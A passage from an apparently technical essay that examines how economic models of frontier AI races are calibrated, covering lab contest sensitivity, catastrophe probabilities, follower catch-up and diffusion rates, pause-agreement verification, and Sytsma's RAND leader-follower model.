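The exponential with the sum is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. The next term discounts the payoff at a rate $r$ per month. The bracket holds the lab's stake: a business worth $B$, which every lab keeps if the industry survives, and a prize $\Pi$, which lab $n$ wins with probability

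$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T(x_n)}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T(x_m)}}$$

The contest sensitivity $\kappa$ determines how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. When $\kappa$ is zero, the prize goes to a lab at random regardless of arrival dates, and when $\kappa$ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost always wins.

Now suppose one lab puts more compute into research and arrives a month earlier. Let $V$ be the cumulative hazard that the industry would add if every lab arrived a month earlier. One lab acting alone adds only $V/N$. In return it gains $r$ from discounting and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ from better odds, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both by $N$ gives the point at which racing labs stop:

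$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

A rule that set the same research share for every lab would lead to a different stopping point. The industry would count all of the added hazard, and no lab would improve its odds by arriving earlier, because the others would too. The best common share therefore satisfies $V = r$.

With Gan's numbers, labs stop at a $V$ of 8.3 percent a month when racing and 0.25 percent under the common rule. If a month's delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.05, the industry as a whole would accept it, but each racing lab would refuse.

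### Where the numbers come from

Gan's parameters fall into the groups below.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Scenario target |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Scenario target |
| Probability of catastrophe under safety cases | 40% | Scenario target |
| Number of labs | 3 | Same scenario |
| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Assumed |
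| Research elasticity $\varepsilon$ | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Safety share of compute $s_0$ | 5% | Assumed |
| Share of hazard from models already in use | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of hazard in the upper half of the capability index | 75% | Assumed |
| Prize share $\pi$ | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate $r$ | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Research share of racing labs | 50% | Imposed |
| Takeoff speed $\theta$ | 0.0175 | Fitted to the 18 months |
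| Scale of the hazard | 0.381 | Fitted to the 75% |
| Safety yield $\sigma$ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Contest sensitivity $\kappa$ | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

Four fitted values reproduce four chosen numbers exactly, but no observations remain to test the fit, and none of the chosen numbers is a historical measurement.

Gan's three risk and timing targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project that proposes ways for the US government to slow frontier development. One proposal is a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company is running and the government would cap it. The post gives hypothetical findings from such assessors, with a timeline of 18 months, a 75 percent risk at full speed, and a risk of around 40 percent with the regime in place. The project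 offers these figures as an example and describes itself as "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty."

Other forecasts differ from the numbers in Gan's example. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. These estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's figure, though nobody knows by how much. Gan also reports that the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this stretch of progress run from 9 to 18 months, so the example's 18 months is at the long end.

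Gan fits the safety yield by treating the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff. Safety research continues during the pause, while both capability and compute stand still. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause itself adds about 0.018, and the knowledge gained during it shrinks the full-speed hazard of 1.386:

$$0.511 = 0.018 + 1.386\,e^{-12\sigma}$$

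This gives $e^{-12\sigma} = 0.356$, so $\sigma$ is 0.086 a month.

Gan models the AI Futures Project's regime as a pause and acknowledges that this is an assumption. The regime the project described would also push companies towards safer architectures, closer monitoring and withdrawing models that misbehave, and it would do most of its slowing late in the takeoff, when the project thinks time is most valuable. Gan attributes the whole fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent to one more year of safety research, so if the other measures produced part of that fall, the fitted yield is too high. At three quarters of the fitted yield, with the contest unchanged, the labs in Gan's model race at the maximum research share of 95 percent and the risk rises to 89 percent.

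The timing of the danger is another assumption, and no record of past AI systems could be used to test it. Gan places three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the upper half of the capability index, which the labs cross in the last three months. The hazard therefore climbs from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 a month at the end.

When a parameter is this uncertain, a modeller can ask how wrong the guess could be before a conclusion fails. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this for the productivity of safety research in the same takeoff model. A regulator wants to promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months, which allows 30 months in total. Without any safety knowledge, use of the final model alone would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard, so the labs need $\ln 57$, or about 4.05, units of knowledge. With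 all their compute in safety research, they would gain 0.236 units a month and need at least 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value ($17.2/30$), no policy could keep both promises.

This answer still depends on the shape of the hazard curve, but not on the 75 percent figure, because Gan scales the cap along with the hazard. A regulator can also use the answer to determine how much evidence about safety research would be enough.

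### Fitting the contest by hand

The contest sensitivity is the last value to fit. At a research share of 50 percent, the hazard curve gives a $V$ of about 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Discounting accounts for 0.25, and another 0.50 arises because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The contest has to supply the remaining 7.5:

$$8.25 = 0.75 + 7.5$$

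Since the contest term is $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ and $N$ is 3, the product $\kappa\pi$ must be 0.0375. Gan assumes that $\pi$ is one half, which makes $\kappa$ 0.075. A prize share of one quarter with a $\kappa$ of 0.15 meets the condition equally well, as does any other pair with the same product:

| Prize share $\pi$ | Size of prize | Contest sensitivity $\kappa$ | Effect of a year's head start on the odds | Rivals' response if one lab slows slightly |
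|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $B$ | 0.150 | 6.0x | (50% research is not an equilibrium) |
| 0.40 | $2B$ | 0.094 | 3.1x | Speed up |
| 0.50 | $3B$ | 0.075 | 2.5x | No change |
| 0.75 | $9B$ | 0.050 | 1.8x | Slow down |

The last column shows why the choice matters. Gan proves that when one of three labs slows a little, its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than $3B$ and speed up if it is worth less. The baseline lies exactly on this boundary. The calibration can't determine which side of it the real labs are on, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to encourage voluntary restraint.

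The pair in the top row fails a stricter test. The stopping condition considers only small changes in speed, but a lab could also give up on the prize and cut its research share to 0.33 percent. Using Gan's figures, the logarithm of the lab's payoff would rise by 0.42 from lower hazard, but fall by 0.09 from arriving 37 months later and by 0.29 from losing almost all chance of the prize. The lab would end up about 4 percent better off, so it wouldn't stay in the race. The same calculation rules out prize shares below roughly 0.3, but not higher ones. A year's head start could therefore multiply the odds by about 1.6 to 4.5.

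### What the model predicts

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

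The top row restates the targets, and the rows below it are the model's output. Racing labs finish in 18 months, but they would take 69 under the best common rule. Much of the safety gain disappears if the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

One lab acting alone achieves much less. If a single lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then share one frontier and none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Real releases are late and incomplete, which would bring back part of the race.

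Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Even if the accord raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

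Gan's main finding is that the contest explains more of the racing than the labs' neglect of the harm they do to each other. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's 6 percent. But the 91 percent depends on removing the contest first. If each lab first takes into account all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average over both orders is 65 percent.

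Gan also warns that the calibration target largely determines how much of the incentive to race comes from the contest. The contest term accounts for 7.5 of the 8.0 difference between the racing labs' stopping point and the common rule's, or 94 percent. Since $\kappa$ is fitted so that the labs reach 50 percent research, that share follows from the target, the number of labs and the discount rate. Changing the prize share and refitting $\kappa$ would give 94 percent again. The figure is therefore not evidence for a reader who already doubts that the contest is this strong.

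### Where no value fits

Changing the risk target reveals a stranger dependence. If Gan scales the safety-case target in proportion, $V$ at any research share rises and falls with the cumulative hazard. That makes it easy to refit the contest for other risk levels, keeping the prize share at one half:

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Cumulative hazard | $V$ at 50% research | Fitted $\kappa$ | Effect of a year's head start on the odds |
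|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 8.25% a month | 0.075 | 2.5x |
| 50% | 0.693 | 4.13% a month | 0.034 | 1.5x |
| 25% | 0.288 | 1.71% a month | 0.010 | 1.1x |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.63% a month | none | |

Contest sensitivity is supposed to describe how strongly customers and investors favour the lab that arrives first. The market is the same in every row, yet the fitted value falls almost eightfold from the first row to the third, only because labs need less incentive to race when racing is less dangerous.

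In the bottom row, labs would put more than half their compute into research even if speed earned no prize, because discounting and the tendency to ignore harm to rivals already justify 0.75 percent a month. The same is true at any full-speed risk below about 11.8 percent, so a modeller who used the researchers' survey medians of 5 to 10 percent as the full-speed risk could not fit Gan's contest.

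The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and delay removes less. For a 9-month takeoff, $V$ peaks at a research share of 16 percent and then declines. The equation has a solution at 50 percent, but the lab's payoff is at a minimum there, and the lab would do better by slowing almost to a stop or racing at the maximum. The AI Futures Model's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, so some of them fall in the range where the calibration fails.

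No $\kappa$ works if the safety-case target is above about 49 percent, or if models already in use account for more than about 79 percent of the hazard.

The model can still predict a race where it fails to fit. Gan also holds $\kappa$ at 0.075 and lets the research share adjust, and labs facing a 9-month takeoff then race at the 95 percent maximum. This seems the more natural test, because there is no obvious reason for the way a market rewards a head start to change with the length of the takeoff.

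### Testing the compute input

Compute growth is the only major input in the table with a good historical record. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan supports the six-month doubling time with a 2022 study of the compute used to train individual AI models. But the race model requires the growth rate of installed compute, and the leading AI supercomputers doubled in speed only every 9.1 months.

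Gan's equation for the arrival date makes it possible to check how much this matters. With $\gamma = \varepsilon g_K$, a lab that uses a research share $x$ instead of the full-speed share $x_0$ arrives at the date $T$ given by

$$e^{\gamma T} = 1 + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\gamma T_0} - 1\right)$$

where $T_0$ is the 18 months at full speed. The common rule cuts the research share from 50 to 0.06 percent, so $(x_0/x)^{\varepsilon}$ is about 28.9. If compute doubles every 6 months, $\gamma$ is 0.0578 and the right-hand side is 53.8, which gives 69 months. If it doubles every 9.1 months, $\gamma$ is 0.0381 and the right-hand side is 29.4, which gives about 89 months.

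Racing labs take 18 months in both cases because that is the target. The slower path moves by 20 months because it relies much more on future compute. Over 69 months at Gan's rate, compute grows about 2,900-fold. By the end, 0.06 percent of that compute is roughly three times the research compute that a racing lab has at the start. The common rule's arrival date therefore depends on extrapolating nearly six years of uninterrupted growth in chips.

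This test changes one input and holds the research share fixed. A full recalibration would refit the other parameters, and the best common share would change too. Gan tried that with compute doubling every 20 months and found that removing the contest first still closed 89 percent of the gap in risk. This stability is less reassuring than it looks, because the refit again sets $\kappa$ so that labs race at 50 percent, while placing no such constraint on the arrival dates.

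### Estimating payoffs from what labs do

Most race models set payoffs more simply than Gan does. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the winner a payoff of 1 and everyone else 0, then chooses the remaining parameters to show how the price of compute affects safety. Such a model can show the direction of an effect, but not its size in months or probabilities.

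Another option is to estimate from historical analogy how much worse off the loser of a race between nations would be, as Currie (2026) does in a draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*. Japan lost the Second World War, yet by 1980 its GDP per head was about 77 percent of America's. Currie takes this as a sign that losers are not treated very harshly and sets the loss at 20 to 30 percent. The choice matters because in Currie's simpler model, the risk that rivals accept is roughly proportional to the loss. But one country's GDP 35 years after a war is weak evidence for what a lab or a nation would lose in a race to AGI.

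Economists who study older technology races have a better method, which is to infer the payoffs from the firms' own decisions. If a firm spends heavily to bring a product out six months sooner, those six months were presumably worth at least that much to it. A common way to turn this idea into estimates is the simulated method of moments:

1. Write down a model of the race with unknown parameters $\Theta$, such as the size of the prize and the contest sensitivity.
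2. Choose several facts about the record, called moments, that depend on those parameters. They might include average research spending, the time between product releases and the way a firm's spending changes after a rival moves ahead.
3. Pick trial values for $\Theta$ and work out each firm's best strategy, given that its rivals also choose their best strategies.
4. Simulate many histories of the industry with those strategies and random luck, and calculate the same moments from them.
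5. Measure the distance between the observed moments $m$ and the simulated ones $\hat m(\Theta)$, then repeat from step 3 until the distance is as small as possible.

The usual measure of distance is

$$Q(\Theta) = \big(m - \hat m(\Theta)\big)^{\top} W \big(m - \hat m(\Theta)\big)$$

where $W$ gives more weight to the moments that the data measure precisely. If $Q$ rises steeply as a parameter moves away from its best value, the data identify that parameter well. If $Q$ stays flat, they don't.

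Gan's fit of the contest resembles this procedure with a single moment, the 50 percent research share, and two unknowns, $\kappa$ and $\pi$. $Q$ is zero for every pair whose product is 0.0375, but a second moment could separate them. In Gan's model, the logarithm of one lab's odds against another equals $\kappa$ times its lead in months. If, to take an invented example, labs with a six-month lead won business from a rival at odds of 1.6 to 1, $\kappa$ would be $\ln 1.6/6$, or 0.078, and the prize share $\pi$ would have to be about 0.48.

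Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated a model of this general kind for the two makers of personal computer processors, Intel and AMD. In the model, the firms choose prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade. Without AMD, product quality would improve 4.2 percent faster, but higher prices would cost consumers $12 billion a year.

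That result conflicts with the usual assumption of race models. In Gan's baseline, a third lab raises the research share from 11 to 50 percent and a fourth raises it to the maximum, but in the processor market a competitor slightly slowed innovation. The finding may not carry over to AI, because computer chips last for years and a monopolist must keep improving them to get its own customers to upgrade, whereas AI customers mostly pay for each use. Still, it shows that modelers should estimate the effect of an extra rival rather than fix its direction in advance, as Gan's model does.

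Igami, an economist at Yale, studied makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998 and asked why established firms adopted new generations of drives later than newcomers did. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to adopt new drives before their rivals. But a new drive took sales from their old ones, and these lost sales explained at least 51 percent of the difference in timing. Gan's payoff leaves out revenue during the takeoff, so it cannot represent a lab that delays a new model to protect an existing product.

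A comparable study of AI labs would need records that outsiders mostly don't have, especially of how each lab divides its compute over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides one real figure from a frontier lab, whose 2026 accounts imply that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending, compared with the 45 percent that Gan assumes. That figure doesn't separate capability research from safety research, and a single year of data can't show how a lab responds when a rival pulls ahead.

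The correction would not change the racing results. A lab's arrival date depends only on its research share relative to the full-speed share, so a higher starting share cancels out when Gan refits the model. The correction matters a great deal in the allocation paper, where Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The answer switches to capability research once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute.

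A study would also need each lab's profits by product, the dates when it could have released models and when it did, and records of customers switching between labs after a release. Even with these data, the sample would be small, because only a handful of frontier labs have competed intensely, and only for a few years. They were also competing for ordinary commercial leads, so a lab's response to a rival's better chatbot might be a poor guide to how it would behave when it thought the final prize was within reach.

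Even with better records of spending, a lab's decisions could reveal at most the risk it believes it is running, which may be far from the true risk. Fast racing is consistent with a large prize and a belief that catastrophe is likely, but also with no prize and a belief that the risk is below about 12 percent. To tell these apart, a modeller would need to know what the decision-makers believed, perhaps from internal risk assessments written before each major training run. Estimating the true risk would require evidence other than labs' behaviour.

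## Estimating how fast rivals catch up

The racing labs in the last section do best under a common rule that stretches the takeoff to 69 months, but only if nobody outside the rule is racing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind, keeps going at full speed, and overtakes the slowed labs in less than 14 months. How long a leader can slow down without being overtaken depends on how far behind the follower is and how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Modellers can measure the gap at least roughly, but so far they have had to assume the amount of copying.

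### How far behind followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's services. The follower lag is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. To calculate it for an open model, a modeller finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well and counts the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark scores. In its June 2026 data, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

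Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2026. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows a longer lag on cyber tasks and on a visual test in which models reason about furniture assembly.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
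| GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open and closed models on furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| China and the United States, by judgement (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | 4 to 8 months |

A lag in months can mislead readers about the capability gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap on the ECI at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so 8 points seems too large a gap for a four-month lag.

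One likely reason is that capability increases in jumps. Suppose the closed frontier stays at 150 points until January and then jumps to 158. An open model that scores 151 in May is 7 points behind, but its lag is four months because the first closed model above 151 came out in January.

Jumps also make the lag sensitive to small errors in the score. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have tied with GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 is almost 11 points wide.

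Modellers often use the lag of open models behind closed ones to estimate China's lag behind the US, since the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The match is imperfect because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, while Google and OpenAI have released open ones. Every lab also has unreleased models, which the measurements above don't cover, and the lead in those could be longer or shorter than the lead in products.

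### From a lag to a catch-up time

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year, which is longer than China's estimated lag of four to eight months. It explains that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off new outputs and algorithms.

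Gan turns this idea into an equation. Let $F$ be the leader's capability, on the same 0-to-1 index as in the last section, and let $F_B$ be the follower's. With time in months,

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,10^{F_B} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The first term is the follower's own research. It grows with the follower's compute, at the rate $\gamma$, and with the follower's capability, because better models speed up research. The second term is diffusion, which is everything the follower learns from the leader. The diffusion rate $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, so diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and falls to zero as the follower catches up.

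The unknowns are $a_B$, the strength of the follower's own research, and $\delta$. Gan fits both to two targets from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The fit works as follows:

1. Running the leader's path back by six months gives the follower's starting capability, $-0.0585$. The leader starts at 0, so the gap is 0.0585.
2. Gan assumes that the follower has been keeping pace, so it now moves as fast as the leader did at that level. That speed is 0.0076 a month.
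3. At the follower's starting capability, $10^{F_B}$ is 0.874. The two terms therefore have to satisfy $0.874\,a_B + 0.0585\,\delta = 0.0076$.
4. Many pairs of values satisfy that condition. Only one of them also makes the follower catch up in exactly 12 months: $a_B = 0.00162$ and $\delta = 0.106$.

With those values, the follower's own research contributes 0.0014 a month at the start and diffusion contributes 0.0062, or 81 percent of the follower's progress. That percentage follows entirely from the two targets, which are both judgements, so it is not an empirical finding about how much China copies.

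### Why the lag can't separate research from copying

The lag and the assumption of equal pace give only the condition in step 3, which is one equation with two unknowns. A follower can be the same distance behind and move at the same speed whether it copies nothing or almost everything, and the two cases differ only after the leader stops.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the second target. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed $a$ and the gap is $G_0$ when the leader stops, the follower catches up in

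$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

where $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing by the lag, which is $G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$ for a follower that was keeping pace, gives

$$\frac{T^*}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

This ratio is close to 1 when the follower does nearly all its own research, and it rises without limit as copying becomes more important. For a catch-up time of 12 months, Gan calculates that a four-month lag implies a diffusion share of 94 percent, a six-month lag 80 percent and an eight-month lag 58 percent. The AI Futures Project's range for the lag is therefore consistent with a follower that copies nearly everything and with one that does about two fifths of the work itself. Uncertainty about the catch-up time has a similar effect. With a six-month lag, a catch-up time of nine months implies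 a diffusion share of 58 percent, and one of 18 months implies 94 percent.

The difference matters to a government that wants to protect a lead. In the simplified version, cutting the follower's own research by 10 percent, perhaps by restricting chip exports, lengthens the catch-up time by about a tenth of the lag. Cutting diffusion by 10 percent, perhaps through better security, lengthens it by about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lag is six months, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If the lag is four months instead, the research cut adds about 0.4 months and the diffusion cut about 0.8, and if it is eight months, the two figures swap.

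It matters even more for an agreement to pause. Gan considers two countries that both stop advancing, although either could break the agreement in secret. The other country then has to notice and restart before the cheat overtakes it. With payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, an honest pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and an undetected breakout 3.2. Inspectors discover a breakout at some monthly rate $m$, and a discovered breakout turns into a race. If a country has $w$ months in which to respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

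$$m \geq \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2 - 1.0}{2.5 - 1.0} = \frac{0.383}{w}$$

Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit of $m$, that limits $m$ to 0.056 a month. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 6.9 months.

Gan sets that response time equal to the follower's catch-up time. The catch-up time shrinks during the pause, even though the capability gap stays the same. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. In Gan's calibration, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year, drops below 6.9 in month 19, and reaches 5.7 after two years.

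The table shows what happens when Gan keeps the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed but changes the mix of research and copying.

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
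| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | never |

Every row fits an observed six-month lag equally well. In the top row, a pause could last a year and a half, but in the bottom row no pause is possible.

Compute records might help to choose between the rows. At a research elasticity of 0.5, a country would need only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute to do its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed. That share of compute seems very low for China. Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer data suggest that China had about a fifth of America's compute in March 2025, which would allow research at $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45 percent, of the leader's speed. In Gan's equation, a follower at that speed gets about 37 percent of its progress from diffusion and catches up in about 7.4 months.

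This is only a rough check, because those data are incomplete and a country's total compute may be a poor guide to what its best labs can use. Chinese labs could also be less productive with the chips they have. But the result is far from the top row. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is a judgement, and a modeller could reasonably question it based on the compute data.

The equation also treats diffusion as smooth and $\delta$ as fixed. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so China might obtain a new model soon after an American lab trains it. A theft would close much of the gap at once. Better security would lower $\delta$, so an estimate fitted to years of poor security would overstate how much the follower could learn afterward.

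### Whether the pauses of 2026 help

A real halt by the leader would show how fast rivals catch up, and in 2026 several labs did stop some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks in the summer. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

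These pauses were too short to be informative. All the followers in the table start at the same speed, and their speeds differ only as the gap closes and diffusion fades. Two weeks into a complete halt, the followers in the top and bottom rows would differ by about 0.3 percent of the original gap. If the gap is 8 ECI points, that is roughly 0.02 points, while the uncertainty for a single model can be more than 10 points. The difference would grow to about 0.8 points after three months and 3 points after six.

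The pauses also fell short of the halt that the equation requires. Each lab stopped particular kinds of training but continued other research, and its competitors kept working. Followers could still learn from every model already on the market. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI with no fixed end date, but the frontier keeps moving even during a long pause at one lab if another takes the lead.

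The year after GPT-4's release may be a better approximation of a frontier that stands still. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, and finds that an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, needed more than a year to match GPT-4. On the same benchmark, the first clear advances over GPT-4 it describes came with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. If the frontier stood nearly still for that year, the time Meta took is close to a catch-up time. That time would fit the AI Futures Project's estimate, but this is one case, and the follower was an American company with a lot of compute.

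DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Averaging the two episodes would combine a case where a rival caught up with a leader that was barely advancing and a case of ordinary lag behind a leader that was still advancing.

Comparing followers that differ in only one respect would give more useful evidence. Comparing two labs with similar compute, where only one could train on the leader's outputs, would show how much that access helps a follower catch up. Comparing one lab's progress before and after a leader blocked its access would also show this, if the lab's compute didn't change at the same time.

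### Sytsma's leader and follower

Gan's equation concerns the capability of frontier models over a few years. Sytsma's RAND model follows two economies for 20 years after one gets a head start in AGI. It tracks three gaps between leader and follower: the quality of their technology ($\Delta x$), how widely they use AI in production ($\Delta z$), and their hardware ($\Delta h$). Each gap is a logarithm, so $\Delta x = 0.69$ means that the leader's technology is twice as good. After the head start ends,

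$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \lambda_z\,\Delta z + \rho\,\Delta x - \tau\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \lambda_h\,\Delta h + \mu\,\Delta y$$

As in the first section, $\beta$ and $\rho$ are the feedbacks between technology and deployment. A negative $\lambda$ means that a gap closes by itself; at $-0.14$ a year, for example, the gap halves in about five years. Higher income $\Delta y$ also pays for more hardware ($\mu$). The $\tau$ term limits deployment when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

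Each range comes from an analogy or a guess.

| Parameter | Range (per year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | Research and development (R&D) loses about 15 percent of its value a year; the upper end is a guess about automated research |
| $\lambda_z$, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Smartphone adoption |
| $\lambda_h$, hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory, 1.25 to 5.5 for a data centre |
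| $\mu$, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |
| $\beta$ and $\rho$ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| $\tau$, hardware limits | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

R&D depreciation is a rather loose analogy for how fast rivals catch up in technology. It measures how quickly knowledge loses value to the firm that produced it. Some of that loss happens because rivals copy the knowledge, but some happens because newer inventions, including the firm's own, replace it.

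The resulting range is also far from Gan's. A diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month is about 1.28 a year and would halve a gap in six and a half months. At Sytsma's fastest rate, halving the gap would take more than two years. Sytsma's variable covers the technology of a whole economy, which should spread more slowly than methods for training models, so the two rates needn't match. But a modeller who used one in place of the other would change the speed of catch-up by a factor of at least four.

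### How an upper limit shapes the result

The positive half of the range for $\lambda_x$ represents a leader whose AI improves itself. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. If automated research makes software progress four times as fast, the leader gains an extra $3 \times 1.4$. Multiplying this by the two shares from the first section, a quarter for what rivals fail to copy and a half for the software progress that counts, gives the limit:

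$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 1.4 = 0.53$$

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. Other plausible fractions give very different limits:

| Share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy | 40% of software progress counts | 50% counts | 60% counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.26 |

A more basic problem with the conversion is that it calculates how much the logarithmic gap grows each year, while $\lambda_x$ multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when $\Delta x$ is 1, which means that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the gap starts there and grows by 0.53 a year, the leader's technology is about 38 times as good after five years, but if the gap grows in proportion to its size at a rate of 0.53, the leader's technology is more than a million times as good. The research estimates cited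 by Sytsma support fixed yearly increases more directly than proportional growth.

In the simulations, Sytsma draws every parameter independently, with each value in its range equally likely. The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital moves either quickly or slowly towards the more productive economy. The simulations cover all eight combinations, with 4,000 runs in total.

In about 79 percent of the runs, the lead is self-reinforcing, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. In 51 percent of all runs, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28 percent with a self-reinforcing lead, the advantage is decisive only in a technical sense, because the leader is on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changes how often leads are self-reinforcing, but it makes the hundredfold gap more common. With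 fast capital, that gap appears in 46 percent of runs after a three-month head start and in 62 percent after a 24-month one.

The 79 percent figure depends heavily on the range for $\lambda_x$. Within Sytsma's other ranges, any positive $\lambda_x$ is enough to make a lead self-reinforcing. Values between −0.30 and 0.50 are positive in 62.5 percent of draws, which accounts for most of the 79 percent. If the upper limit were 0.17, the smallest in the table above, $\lambda_x$ would be positive in only 36 percent of draws. If it were 1.26, $\lambda_x$ would be positive in 81 percent.

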